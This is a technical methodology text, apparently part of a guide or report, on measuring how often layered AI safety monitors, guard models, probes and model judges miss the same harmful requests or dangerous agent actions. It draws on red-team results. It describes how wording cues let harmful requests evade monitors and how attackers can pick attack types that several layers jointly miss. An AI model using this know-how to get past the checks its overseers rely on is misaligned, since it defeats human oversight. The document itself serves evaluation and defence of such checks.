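Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found a cue of this kind in seven monitors for Google's Gemma-4-31B model. Four were guard models that read the user's request, and two were probes that read the protected model's internal activity. The seventh, Latent Guard, compared that activity with typical patterns for harmful and harmless requests. Karne set each monitor to flag 1% of ordinary harmless requests, then tested it on 647 harmful requests, each in three versions that asked for the same thing but differed in one feature of wording.

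Gemma answered 12 of the requests when the cue was strongest and 340 when it was weakest. The monitors also flagged fewer requests when the cue was weakest. Meta's Llama Guard 3, for example, flagged 94% with the strongest cue and 15% with the weakest. Gemma refused 344 requests with the strongest cue but answered them in another version, and the monitors missed between 153 and 321 of these. The monitors were least reliable on the requests that Gemma failed to refuse, which are the ones a monitor is supposed to catch.

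Karne also tested whether the monitors missed the same requests as each other. Of the 21 pairs, 15 missed more of the 344 requests together than predicted if their misses were independent, but the excess was never large. The worst pair, WildGuard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, missed 203 together, compared with a predicted 180. Only four pairs had a 95% interval entirely above the prediction.

These small excesses understate the cue's effect. Gemma answered the 344 requests because the cue was weak in them, so the cue hardly varies within this group. A cue produces coupling when some violations have it and others don't. With the weakest cue, Qwen3Guard missed 60% of the 647 requests and WildGuard missed 46%. With the strongest, each missed about 1%. If an operator received equal numbers of weakest-cue and strongest-cue requests, the monitors' overall miss rates would be 30.5% and 23.5%, and multiplying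 these predicts a joint miss rate of 7.2%. If the two monitors missed independently within each group, the actual joint rate would be 13.8%, giving a φ of 0.34. The cue alone would produce about as much coupling as researchers have found between judges from different companies.

Based on the same calculation, an assessor can look for a cue by grouping violations by the suspected feature and comparing the monitors within each group. If φ is high over all violations but close to zero within the groups, the feature accounts for most of the coupling.

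Karne also shifted Qwen3Guard's internal activity in the direction associated with the cue, without changing the text. This raised the share of answered requests that it flagged from 26% to 100%, while random shifts of the same size had almost no effect. A shift calculated from harmless requests alone raised the share to 96%, so the guard was responding to wording much more than to content.

Cues are learned, so different training data can change them. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard in several ways and measured recall, the share of violations caught, on new requests that Gemma had answered. Every version flagged about 1% of the harmless requests used to set its threshold.

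| Training data | Recall | False alarms on harmless requests with a weak cue |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 24% | 0.6% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording, ordinary harmless requests | 42% | 0.2% |
| Harmful requests at every strength of the cue, ordinary harmless requests | 98% | 16.1% |
| Harmful and harmless requests at every strength of the cue | 89% | 1.1% |

The 98% in the third row came with false alarms. In that training set, examples with a weak cue were nearly always harmful, so the guard learned to treat the weak cue itself as a warning. Balancing the harmless examples removed most of the false alarms and kept most of the gain. Karne also tried a common remedy for false alarms, adding harmless requests that look harmful. Adding 1,350 of them to the data in the second row reduced recall to about 4%, because many of them also had a weak cue. When they were added to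 the balanced data, recall stayed high, but the improvement on other benchmarks disappeared.

If two developers use the same unbalanced dataset, both checks will probably learn the same shortcut. This is an inference, because the retraining tests measured one guard at a time. The seven original monitors provide little evidence for or against it. Both probes and Latent Guard used WildGuardMix, the dataset that WildGuard's developers published with it. WildGuard's joint misses with these three monitors exceeded the number predicted if monitors failed independently by 8% to 10%. Its joint misses with the three guards from other companies exceeded the prediction by 4% to 13%, so the pairs known to share a dataset fell within the range of the other pairs.

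Checks can also learn the same cue from separate datasets. If harmful requests in the real world tend to have a certain feature, checks trained on any representative sample will learn it. It may matter more to an assessor whether a dataset's harmless examples cover the same kinds of wording as its harmful ones than whether two vendors bought the same dataset.

### Why correlated errors are weak evidence of shared data

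Researchers sometimes infer shared training data from correlated errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. The pairwise correlations between the models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made little difference.

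Spiro suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as possible causes, but doesn't try to separate their effects. Accuracy may be another cause, since Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong. Any of these would produce the same three correlations.

The way of measuring error makes the inference weaker still. Spiro defines it as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Every model's error on a question therefore contains the same outcome, which creates a correlation even between forecasters who have nothing in common. Imagine two people who ignore the questions and pick probabilities at random between 0 and 1. If half the outcomes are yes, the variance of the outcomes is 1/4 and the variance of each person's forecasts is 1/12. The correlation between their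 errors is then

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

This is as high as two of the three values for the AI models. The models did far better than random guessing, so 0.75 isn't the right baseline for them, but the right baseline isn't zero either. Spiro contrasts the results with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier work, but that comparison is only fair if the earlier work measured errors in the same way.

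Spiro's argument that the models inherited human biases from their training data has a similar problem. Before the release of ChatGPT, human forecasters' average errors on five groups of topics had a correlation of 0.87 with those of the models, but this is based on only five points and has a p-value of 0.053. The human and model averages also include many of the same outcomes, which would make them look alike even without inheritance.

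Gorbett and colleagues tested the effect of shared training data directly by changing only the data used to train their linear probes, which judged whether claims were true or false. Normally, both probes in a pair learned from the same labelled claims. The researchers split those claims into two halves, trained one probe on each, and measured the errors again. With logistic regression, the correlation between the two probes' errors fell by 0.043, roughly a tenth of its original value. With mass-mean probes, it did not fall. The share of false claims that both probes accepted stayed the same for both probe types.

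Even the 0.043 may overstate the effect of sharing the claims, because each probe also had only half as much data and made more errors. The test covers only the labelled claims used to fit the probes, not the underlying models' training text. As in Bommasani and colleagues' first experiment, both halves came from the same source, so any cue or labelling mistake common in that source was present in each. An operator who retrains one of two checks on a fresh sample from the same dataset should expect little improvement. Examples from another source, labelled by people following a separately written policy, would at least give the second check a chance to learn something different.

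## Measuring joint misses on the same cases

An assessor who knows that two checks share a provider, an author or a dataset can guess φ from the average for such pairs, but a particular pair may be far from that average. To measure φ for that pair, the assessor has to run both checks on the same violations and count how many both miss. The arithmetic is easy, but finding suitable violations and deciding what counts as a miss are hard, and a mistake in either can reverse the result.

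### The procedure

1. Collect cases that are known violations, plus harmless cases if false alarms matter. Note where each case came from and whether anyone used it to tune one of the checks.
2. Decide which verdicts count as a catch before seeing any results.
3. Run every check on every case, including cases that another layer would have stopped.
4. Record every verdict, with the date and the exact version of the model that gave it.
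5. For each pair of checks, count the violations that both miss, that only one misses and that neither misses. Count separately the violations that the whole stack misses.
6. Calculate the joint miss rate and its interval, and compare the rate with the product of the miss rates.

Step 3 rules out most production logs. If a stack stops processing a case as soon as one check flags it, the second check only receives cases that the first one passed, so the logs contain no results from the second check on the rest.

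Joint misses are often rare, so the confidence interval for their rate should be exact, and the usual choice is the Clopper–Pearson interval. The 95% interval excludes a rate only if that rate would produce a count at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, less than 2.5% of the time. The textbook shortcut of adding and subtracting two standard errors fails for small counts. With 2 joint misses in 560 cases, it gives a negative lower limit.

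For two checks, Fisher's exact test gives the probability of at least the observed number of joint misses if the checks miss independently. For a larger panel, an assessor can use the permutation test that Zhou and Lin (2026) applied to three model judges in *JuryProbe*. They randomly shuffled which cases each judge missed, keeping each judge's number of misses the same, and repeated this 3,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with at least as many cases missed by all three judges as in the original data.

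### Five layers and 560 dangerous actions

Yang's study of checks on AI agents' actions is a good worked example because it follows this procedure closely and documents its own mistakes. It covers 560 actions that a check should block, such as commands that destroy data or expose passwords, and 379 harmless ones. The five layers are a rule filter with 174 text patterns and four model judges, which are OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

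The table gives the results for two pairs. An action that a layer sent to a human for review counts as caught here.

| Of 560 dangerous actions | Haiku and Opus | Rule filter and Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Both miss | 29 | 7 |
| Only the first misses | 30 | 68 |
| Only Opus misses | 30 | 52 |
| Neither misses | 471 | 433 |
| Joint miss rate (95% interval) | 5.2% (3.5% to 7.4%) | 1.3% (0.5% to 2.6%) |
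| Product of the miss rates | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| φ | 0.43 | −0.02 |
| Multiplication-equivalent layers | 1.32 | 2.06 |

Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5% of the actions. When Haiku missed an action, Opus also missed it 49% of the time, so multiplying their miss rates underestimates their joint miss rate by a factor of almost five. The rule filter missed slightly more actions than Haiku (13.4%), but it worked much better alongside Opus. Opus missed only 9% of the actions that the filter missed, which is about the same as its overall miss rate.

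The other pairs followed the same pattern. With reviews counted as misses, any two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 multiplication-equivalent layers, and the rule filter with any one judge was worth 1.9 to 2.1. The four judges combined missed 19 actions, while the rule filter combined with a single judge missed 7 to 14, depending on the judge. This is probably because the filter matches patterns in the text while the judges interpret it. But Yang could usefully compare only these two kinds of check, so the study can't show how different two methods need to be to avoid missing the same actions.

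Using a judge from another vendor helped little. Pairs of Claude models were worth 1.22 to 1.32 layers, and pairs that included GPT-5.5 were worth 1.34 to 1.44. However, the GPT-5.5 verdicts came from an older collection with no record of the model's version or settings, so the difference may not be due to the vendor. Yang therefore ran a judge from a third vendor, DeepSeek, on 431 of the actions and kept full records. Its pairs with the other four judges were worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers, about the same as the Claude pairs.

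A layer's accuracy was a poor guide to how many of the other layers' misses it would catch. For each of the four possible stacks of three judges, Yang counted how many of the stack's missed actions the rule filter or a fourth judge would catch. Across the four stacks, the filter caught 86 and the fourth judge caught 22. Yang then added rules for cloud services to the filter, which cut its own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. The improved filter still caught 86 of the stacks' misses, because the new rules only caught actions that these stacks already stopped.

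Two layers can also be coupled in their false alarms without detectable coupling in their misses, as the rule filter and the DeepSeek judge were. Each raised false alarms on 17 of 246 harmless actions. They shared six of these, whereas independence predicts about one. All six were commands that looked like data theft or probing.

### Mistakes that change the count

The layers in Yang's study could answer "review", which sends the action to a human. GPT-5.5 gave this answer for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, more than the other four layers combined. If reviews count as catches, GPT-5.5 is the best judge by far, with a miss rate of 1.4%. Counting them as misses raises that rate to 9.8% and the number of joint misses with Haiku from 6 to 31. Five of the study's conclusions depended on this choice, and counting reviews as catches made GPT-5.5 look better in all five.

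Which of the two ways of counting is right depends on what the stack does with escalated actions. If nobody reads them and the system carries them out anyway, an escalation counts as a miss. If a human reviews them, that person is another check, whose miss rate the assessor should measure on the escalated cases. Yang had no data on reviewers and reported every result both ways, which is a sensible default.

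The second problem was that the model changed during the test. Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but the provider's service answered 50 of the 112 batches with Claude Opus 4.8. In 36 of those 50, the only sign was a field recording which model had served the call. The older model judged 79% of the dangerous actions in one collection of cases and 32% in another, so a difference in results between the collections could have come from the change of model.

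Yang planned to analyse only the version that judged the majority of batches, but that would have left 279 of the 560 actions. Yang instead kept all 560 and also reported the two versions separately. Neither version correlated much with the rule filter (φ of 0.05 and −0.07), so the substitution did little harm here. It could easily have done more, because Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 dangerous actions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21.

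Fixing the model version did not make the miss rates repeatable either. Opus 4.8 missed 48 actions in one collection of verdicts and 72 in another that presented the cases differently. The coupling was steadier when Yang repeated the test with fixed versions of the three Claude models. Pairs of judges were worth 1.20 to 1.37 layers, and a judge paired with the rule filter was worth 1.88 to 2.18, nearly the same as before. An assessor may therefore have to remeasure miss rates more often than φ, although one study is weak evidence for that.

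The source of the cases matters even more. The rule filter missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in two of the three collections. Its developers had tuned it on the first of these and added rules whenever a case in the second exposed a gap. On the third collection, which came from the same project but covered topics the rules had not targeted, it missed 46 of 87 (53%). Yang also tested the filter on 558 pieces of risky code from a different research team, and it missed 431 (77%).

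The judges did badly on the other team's cases too, missing 60% to 73% of them. The rule filter's misses also overlapped more with theirs. On a scale where 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence, pairs of the filter and a judge scored 0.86 to 1.10 on the original cases but 0.43 to 0.49 on the other team's. Two checks that seem independent on familiar violations may not be independent on unfamiliar ones. At least some of the test cases should come from people who built none of the checks, and the assessor should report results for each source separately.

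Notes attached to a case can also reveal the answer. Of the 560 dangerous actions, 126 came with a description containing a telltale word. Yang hid the descriptions from the judges, then showed them to the DeepSeek judge as an experiment. Its misses on the third collection fell from five to none. If two checks read such a note, they will catch the same cases because of a clue that won't exist in real use.

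The last problem is that joint misses are rare, which makes estimates of their rate imprecise. With k joint misses, the margin of error is roughly 2/√k of the estimate. It is about 37% for Haiku and Opus, with 29 joint misses, and about 75% for the rule filter and Opus, with 7. Reaching a margin of 20% takes about 100 joint misses. At the observed rates, that would require about 1,900 violations for the first pair and 8,000 for the second. Only two of the 560 actions got past all five layers, so the data are barely enough to distinguish one good stack from another.

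Large samples are possible when failures are common and a program can score them. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two agents running on the same model failed 39.4% and 37.2% of their missions. They failed together on 36.3%, compared with the 14.6% predicted if their failures were independent. With 2,177 joint failures in about 6,000 missions, the margin of error on the joint failure rate is about one percentage point.

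### Why "no coupling detected" is not independence

The rule filter and Opus missed 1.3% of actions together, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. But with only seven joint misses, the data are also compatible with a good deal of coupling. If the true rate is at the top of the interval, 2.6%, the pair misses 80% more actions than it would under independence. A test may therefore find no significant coupling because it had too little data.

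To support a claim of independence, a researcher has to turn the test around. The first step is to state how large a departure would still be negligible, and the second is to show that the data rule out anything larger. Yang did this with the odds ratio, which for two checks is

(both miss × neither misses) / (only the first misses × only the second misses)

The odds ratio is 1 for independent checks. From the table, it is (29 × 471) / (30 × 30) = 15.2 for Haiku and Opus, and (7 × 433) / (68 × 52) = 0.86 for the rule filter and Opus. Yang decided in advance to count a pair as independent if the 90% interval for its odds ratio lay entirely between 0.5 and 2.

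None of the rule filter's four pairs passed. The interval ran from 0.37 to 1.79 with Opus and from 0.31 to 10.02 with GPT-5.5. For three of the pairs, the interval would have been too wide even if the observed odds ratio had been 1. By a standard approximation, two independent checks with the same miss rates as the rule filter and Opus would need about 1,600 violations for an 80% chance of passing, nearly three times as many as the study had.

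Yang also tried a looser criterion, a φ reliably below 0.30, and all four pairs met it. But so did GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, two judges that were clearly coupled, with an odds ratio of 8.5. With reviews counted as catches, they missed 1.4% and 17% of the actions. At those rates φ cannot exceed 0.27, so the pair would meet the criterion even if every action missed by the judge with fewer misses was also missed by the other. Yang had planned to run the judge pairs through the same test as a control, and rejected the criterion when this pair passed. Yang concluded that the study detected no coupling between the rule filter and the judges but did not establish that they were independent.

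An assessor who finds no coupling should use the upper end of the interval for the joint miss rate in any safety estimate. For the rule filter and Opus, that is 2.6%.

### How much of the coupling is difficulty?

Stratification is the usual way to separate coupling due to hard cases from coupling due to a shared flaw. The assessor scores each violation for difficulty and groups violations with similar scores. For each group, the assessor multiplies the two layers' miss rates together, then multiplies the result by the number of violations in the group. The sum across groups is the number of joint misses expected from difficulty alone.

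Suppose two checks each miss 100 of 1,000 violations. They miss 40 of the same violations, but would be expected to miss only 10 together if they failed independently. Suppose also that 200 of the violations are hard, and that each check misses 60 of the hard ones (30%) and 40 of the other 800 (5%). If the checks failed independently within each group, they would be expected to jointly miss 200 × 0.3² = 18 hard violations and 800 × 0.05² = 2 others, or 20 in all. Difficulty therefore accounts for 10 of the 30 excess joint misses.

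The difficulty score must exclude the pair's own misses, or their joint misses would help determine which cases count as hard. For each pair of judges, Yang scored an action by how many of the other layers missed it. When the score used only the other two judges, difficulty accounted for 54% of the excess joint misses if reviews counted as catches and 62% if they counted as misses. Including the rule filter lowered these shares to 32% and 48%. The filter's misses are weak evidence of which actions are hard for a judge, so including them adds noise to the score.

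The score can also err in the other direction, by counting a shared flaw as difficulty. If all four judges learned the same mistake in training, the other two will miss the same actions as the pair, and those actions will be scored as difficult. Yang also points out that joint misses left unexplained by difficulty are not evidence of a shared flaw. The study did test one possible shared flaw, a weakness against commands disguised by encoding or indirect wording, and found that two judges missed those commands together less often than other commands.

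Other researchers have reported very different shares.

| Study | What the share refers to | How the researchers measured difficulty | Share due to difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Accuracy a panel of nine loses through coupling | Disagreement among 100 people | 6.8% with three groups, 13.5% with ten |
| Yang | Excess joint misses of two judges | Misses by the other layers | 32% to 62% |
| Alotaibi and Ahmed, first model | Average φ between safeguards | How often attacks succeeded with no safeguard | 71% |
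| Alotaibi and Ahmed, second model | Average φ between safeguards | How often attacks succeeded with no safeguard | 34% |

These numbers measure different quantities, so they don't contradict each other. Kohli's 6.8% is a share of lost accuracy, and a small φ has little effect on accuracy. Nine judges who are each right two times in three will usually reach the right majority whether φ is 0 or 0.06. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, the average φ was 0.060, compared with 0.391 in the real data. Dividing the first figure by the second attributes about 15% of the coupling to difficulty, more than twice its share of lost accuracy, using the same data and difficulty groups.

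The measures of difficulty differ even more. Kohli scored difficulty for people. Alotaibi and Ahmed studied safeguards placed around a single model and measured how easily attackers got harmful answers from that model without any safeguard. On the first model, five of the six safeguards in this comparison barely reduced the attackers' success, so the outcome with any one of those five was close to the outcome with none. A difficulty score based on the unprotected model was therefore bound to explain most of the coupling.

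The second model refused far more often. With no safeguard in place, attacks on it succeeded for about 15 of the 100 harmful requests, compared with 74 for the first model, and the share due to difficulty was half as large. That share was 48% with a different kind of attack on the first model, and 83% with a different statistical method applied to the original data. In all of these tests, the attackers searched for new prompts against each safeguard, so the correlations describe which harmful requests got through, not which identical inputs two safeguards both missed.

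The share therefore depends on the cases, the standard of comparison and the outcome, so a share measured on one stack shouldn't be assumed to hold for another. An operator can find out whether replacing a check would help without knowing the share, by running the proposed replacement on the violations that the other check misses and counting how many it catches.

### Planted errors

Known violations are often scarce, but an operator can make more by inserting errors into correct material. Zhou and Lin took 300 claims that a fact-checking dataset marks as true and changed either a number or a name in each. They asked three small language models from different companies whether the claims were true. The models' misses had an average φ of 0.40 for altered numbers and 0.37 for altered names. All three models accepted the same false claim more often than expected if their misses were independent,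 by a factor of 3.1 for numbers and 18 for names. The factors can differ this much at almost the same φ because a given correlation multiplies the rate of joint misses by more when misses are rarer.

Planting errors also lets researchers change one condition and rerun the test. When Zhou and Lin gave the same three judges a trusted reference text for each claim, the judges no longer unanimously accepted any false claim, so better evidence fixed that problem without a change of judges.

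A test that plants errors in records also needs the unaltered records, because a check that flags everything will catch every error. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, made 416 faulty records of an AI agent working with patient files, each with one error, such as a dose ten times too high or a skipped laboratory test. LLM judges given only the agent's final answer flagged 56% of the correct records. When the error left that answer unchanged, they flagged the faulty records no more often than the correct originals. Ghafouri also made 60 copies with harmless edits, such as reordered fields, to check that judges weren't reacting to the editing itself.

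In the same study, a rule-based checker and the model judges together caught 97% of the planted errors, a joint miss rate of about 3%. However, the checker looks for much the same kinds of error that Ghafouri planted, including wrong patients, wrong doses and skipped tests, so it may do worse on errors nobody anticipated.

Whoever plants the errors chooses how hard they are to find, which partly determines the result. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a benchmark with errors of graded severity in real scientific papers, reports that nearly every system found a larger share of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones. If two checks each miss 5% of blatant errors and 45% of subtle ones, independently within each group, a test with only subtle errors gives a φ of 0. A test of the same checks with equal numbers of both kinds gives 0.21. Planted errors should match the range of difficulty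 expected in real use, or the assessor should at least report each level separately.

Ghanem proposes reporting results separately for each class of flaw when measuring whether a tester shares the builder's blind spots. A fixed rule can be independent of a model judge on the flaws it covers but useless on all others, and an overall average would hide this difference.

### A lower bound without labels

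In ordinary use, nobody has labelled the cases, and planted errors may not resemble real ones. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove that two models share at least some errors even when nobody knows the right answers. It uses pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Each model judges the two claims separately.

A model that accepts the false claim in a pair has done one of two things. It has accepted both claims, which we can call A, or it has accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which we can call a flip, F. The rate at which two models accept the same false claim is therefore

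P(A₁, A₂) + P(A₁, F₂) + P(F₁, A₂) + P(F₁, F₂)

The first term is the share of pairs where both models accept both claims. We can count these pairs without knowing which claim is true, because a model that accepts two contradictory claims must be wrong about one of them. The other terms can't be negative, so the first term is a lower bound on the rate of shared errors.

In Gorbett and colleagues' example, two models judge 100 pairs of one true and one false claim. Both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs, so the rate of shared errors is 10%. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim, which gives a lower bound of 6% without labels. In the other 4, at least one model rejects the true claim, so those pairs don't count toward the bound.

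The most serious gap is shared flips, where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. If both accept "larger" and reject "smaller", their answers are consistent and they agree, whichever claim is true, so the verdicts alone can't show whether both models are right or both are wrong. The best available upper bound on shared errors is the rate at which both models accept at least one claim in common. This bound is too loose to be useful, because for the models' own answers it was typically 71% to 94% when the actual rate of shared errors was 2% to 33%.

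The share of shared errors that the bound detects depends on how the models tend to answer. It detected 71% to 98% of the shared errors in the models' own answers, partly because the models tended to answer yes to everything. With a stricter threshold for accepting a claim, the range was 30% to 78%. For probes trained to answer both claims in a pair consistently, it was 5% to 39% on three of the four datasets. A bound close to zero can therefore mean that two models share few errors or that their shared errors are consistent across the claims in a pair.

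The two claims in a pair also must not both be true. If they are, two models that accept both are right, but the count wrongly includes an error. The pairs in this study came from the structure of existing datasets, but an operator would have to write or generate them, so a person should review a sample.

An operator could apply the method to two model judges by asking each whether an action breaks the policy and, in a separate session, whether it complies. If both judges answer yes to both questions, they share an error. Without a label, the operator can't tell whether the error is a miss or a false alarm, and would have to review these cases by hand to get a lower bound on joint misses.

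## What red-team evasion shows about coupling

A red team is a group of people or programs that attack a system on its owner's behalf. It searches for violations that will get past the checks, whereas a fixed set of test cases can only reveal misses among the violations it contains. If the red team gets a violation past every layer, the stack has joint misses, but independent layers have joint misses too. To find out whether two layers are coupled, an assessor has to compare how often the red team got past both with how often it got past each one.

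### Eight successes in 200 attempts

Suppose two layers each miss 10% of attacks, and a red team gets 8 of its 200 attempts past both. Independent layers would have a joint miss rate of 1%, or about 2 successes, but the observed rate is 4%. To see how strongly the result favours the higher rate, divide its probability at 4% by its probability at 1%:

(0.04/0.01)⁸ × (0.96/0.99)¹⁹² ≈ 178

The result is 178 times more likely if the true joint miss rate is 4%. This is strong evidence of coupling only if the 10% miss rate for each layer applies to this red team. A more skilled team might get 20% of its attempts past each layer, and independent layers would then have a joint miss rate of 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, the same rate this team achieved.

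The table shows three red teams that each made 200 attempts and got 8 past both layers.

| Past the first layer | Past the second layer | Past both | Expected past both if independent | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 40 | 40 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 80 | 80 | 8 | 32 | −0.50 |

Only the first row is evidence of coupling. If the layers were independent, at least 8 joint misses would occur in that row about once in 7,000 experiments (Fisher's exact test). In the last row, the layers tend to miss different attacks, even though the red team evaded each layer as often as in the other rows.

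The separate miss rates must therefore come from the same attacker and the same attempts as the joint rate. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for protecting government chatbots, shows how easily a calculation can break this rule. It multiplies bypass rates for four layers, which it estimates from the literature, so the rates describe different attackers. It then warns that three of the layers all depend on interpreting meaning and may fail together, and adjusts the product with a correlation ρ:

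P = (independent estimate)^(1−ρ) × (worst layer's rate)^ρ

If two layers each miss 10% of cases, they both miss 2.1% when ρ is 0.33, but 4% when φ is 0.33. Putting a measured φ into this formula in place of ρ would therefore understate how often both layers miss.

As with a fixed set of test cases, every layer also has to record a verdict on every attempt. Suppose a stack stops at the first objection, and 20 of 200 attempts pass the first layer and 8 of those 20 also pass the second. The joint miss rate is 4%, but the second layer's overall miss rate is unknown because it never judged the other 180 attempts. That rate could be 40%, which would make the layers independent, or 10%, which would mean the second layer does much worse on attacks that the first has missed.

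Repeating an attack can make the evidence look stronger than it is. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which one participant contributed 63 nearly identical attacks, which succeeded in 21 different scenarios. Suppose the 200 attempts in the example were really 25 ideas, each tried eight times with the same result every time. The 8 successes then come from a single idea, and the evidence for 4% over 1% falls from 178 to 1 to about 2 to 1. A red team should therefore report how many distinct ideas it tried as well as how many attempts it made.

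A report that gives only the successes is even weaker evidence about coupling. "We got past all three layers" proves that a joint miss exists, which helps whoever has to repair the stack, but it can't be used to estimate φ without the number of failed attempts.

### When nothing gets past both layers

If none of 200 attempts passes both layers, the joint miss rate, J, may still be above zero. The usual upper limit is the value of J that gives a 5% chance of 200 failed attempts in a row. Solving (1 − J)²⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives J = 1.5%, which is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. The two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval gives a slightly higher upper limit of 1.8%.

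How strongly zero successes in 200 attempts counts against coupling depends on each layer's individual miss rate. If each layer missed 10% of the attempts, a φ of 0.33 would give a joint miss rate of 4%, and the chance of no joint misses in 200 attempts would be about 1 in 3,500. Zero successes would be good evidence against that much coupling. If each layer missed only 1%, however, even complete overlap would give a joint miss rate of just 1%, and 200 attempts would produce no joint misses 13% of the time. A red team would then need about 30,000 attempts without success to bring the upper limit on the joint miss rate down to 0.01%, the rate expected if the layers fail independently.

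Alotaibi and Ahmed ran 300 automated searches on one model for a prompt that would defeat a seven-layer stack, and none succeeded. They report only that they found no successful attack within the search budget, and don't claim that the miss rate is zero. The approximation gives an upper limit of 1% on the miss rate, but the true limit should be somewhat higher because the searches covered only 100 harmful requests, with three searches for each. One of the seven layers missed only 1.3% of attacks by itself, so the result is little evidence of whether the others added anything.

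### Attackers choose the cases

For ordinary faults, an engineer can treat the mix of cases as fixed, even if it is unknown. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) applied Littlewood and Miller's covariance formula to network intrusion detection systems. Both terms of the formula, the product of the average miss rates and the covariance, depend on how common each attack is, which attackers control.

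Imagine three kinds of attack on a two-layer stack, with independent misses within each kind.

| Kind of attack | First layer misses | Second layer misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 40% | 0.8% |
| B | 40% | 2% | 0.8% |
| C | 40% | 40% | 16% |

A red team that makes 48% of its attempts with A, 48% with B and 4% with C will find that each layer misses 21.8% of attempts. Both layers miss the same attempt 1.4% of the time, compared with the 4.7% expected if they were independent, so they look better than independent, with a φ of about −0.2. Once attackers discover that C works best and use only C, φ rises only to zero, but the joint miss rate rises to 16%, more than ten times what the red team found. A low φ therefore gives little assurance against an attacker who can choose a kind of attack that both layers handle badly.

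Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring detectors separately for each kind of attack. Their reasoning also gives an upper limit on how often both layers miss, without needing data on joint misses. For each kind, the limit is the better layer's miss rate. In the example, the limits are 2%, 2% and 40%, which average 3.5% when weighted by the red team's mix of attacks. This is far below 21.8%, the limit from the overall miss rates, so the second layer helps against this mix. The table also shows what the operator should repair first.

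### Three quantities that sound alike

"The red team beat both layers" can describe three different experiments, which Alotaibi and Ahmed separate.

| What the red team attacks | What the experiment measures |
|---|---|
| Each layer separately, with new inputs for each | Whether attackers can reach the same harmful goals past both layers |
| Both layers with the same inputs | Whether one input passes both |
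| The assembled stack | What an attacker can achieve against the system in use |

The joint-miss formula applies only to the second experiment, since its two miss rates must describe the same inputs.

The results can differ widely even for independent layers. Suppose a red team has 100 harmful goals and tries ten inputs per goal in each test, and each of two independent layers has a 10% chance of missing any given input. When the team attacks the layers separately, it gets at least one input past each layer for about 65 goals. For about 42 goals it gets past both, though not necessarily with the same input. Yet only 1% of inputs would pass both layers, and ten tries per goal against the assembled stack would succeed for about 10 goals.

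Red-teaming researchers are often confused about what a success rate counts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a study that reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another. The study counted the first method as successful on a request if the best of 392 responses was harmful, but allowed the second only one response per request. A request with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time, so the two rates can't show which method is better or be used in the same calculation of φ.

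None of the three experiments can replace another. Attacks on each layer separately may achieve the same goal, but with inputs that the other layer would have caught. Testing both layers on the same inputs solves that problem, but an attacker facing the real stack can search for inputs that pass both. Such inputs may be much rarer than those that pass either layer, and an earlier layer may change what a later one receives.

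Attacking the assembled stack gives the operator the most relevant miss rate, but little evidence of what causes the misses. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) studied three combinations of defences against inputs designed to fool neural networks, including one made up of three independently developed defences. An attacker who adapted to each combination as a whole defeated all three combinations. This shows that the combinations were weak against that attacker, but not that the defences within them would miss the same inputs as one another if an attacker ignored the combination.

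### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three quantities on the same set of safeguards. Their main target was Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. It gave harmful answers to only 7% of the harmful requests in their original wording, but was much easier to defeat with prompts an attacker had refined. They protected it with a guard classifier, two probes that read the model's internal activity, a filter based on how predictable the text is to the model, a simple statistic that flags unusual text, an added instruction to encourage refusal, and an aggregator that runs slightly altered copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote.

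Alotaibi and Ahmed then used an automated attacker, which was told which safeguard it faced, to search for prompts that would achieve each of 100 harmful goals. They ran the search three times with different random seeds against each safeguard, and three times with no safeguard. An attack counted as successful if the model gave a harmful answer.

#### Goals reached past separate layers

Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that exclude the guard classifier, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, higher than between model judges from different companies. Two runs of the same search with no safeguard also tended to succeed on the same goals, with an average φ of 0.62. No layer could have caused that correlation, which arose because some goals are easier to reach than others. The high values between safeguards are therefore not strong evidence of serious shared weaknesses, as they would normally be.

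Five of the 15 pairs exceeded 0.62, by at most 0.026. The three estimates behind the 0.62 ranged from 0.56 to 0.66, and a typical 95% interval for a pair was 0.34 wide. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that any pair of safeguards made the same goals reachable more often than the attack alone did. It also doesn't show that the safeguards are independent.

This result was close to inevitable for most pairs, because five of the six safeguards barely changed the search's success rate, which was 74% with no safeguard. Comparing two of those five is almost the same as comparing two runs with no safeguard, so φ should be close to 0.62. The study is more informative about how to interpret such correlations than about whether effective safeguards are coupled.

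The guard classifier's φ with the other safeguards was only 0.01 to 0.11. These values are also hard to interpret, because the classifier let 3% of attacks succeed, which left few successes that could overlap with successes against the other safeguards.

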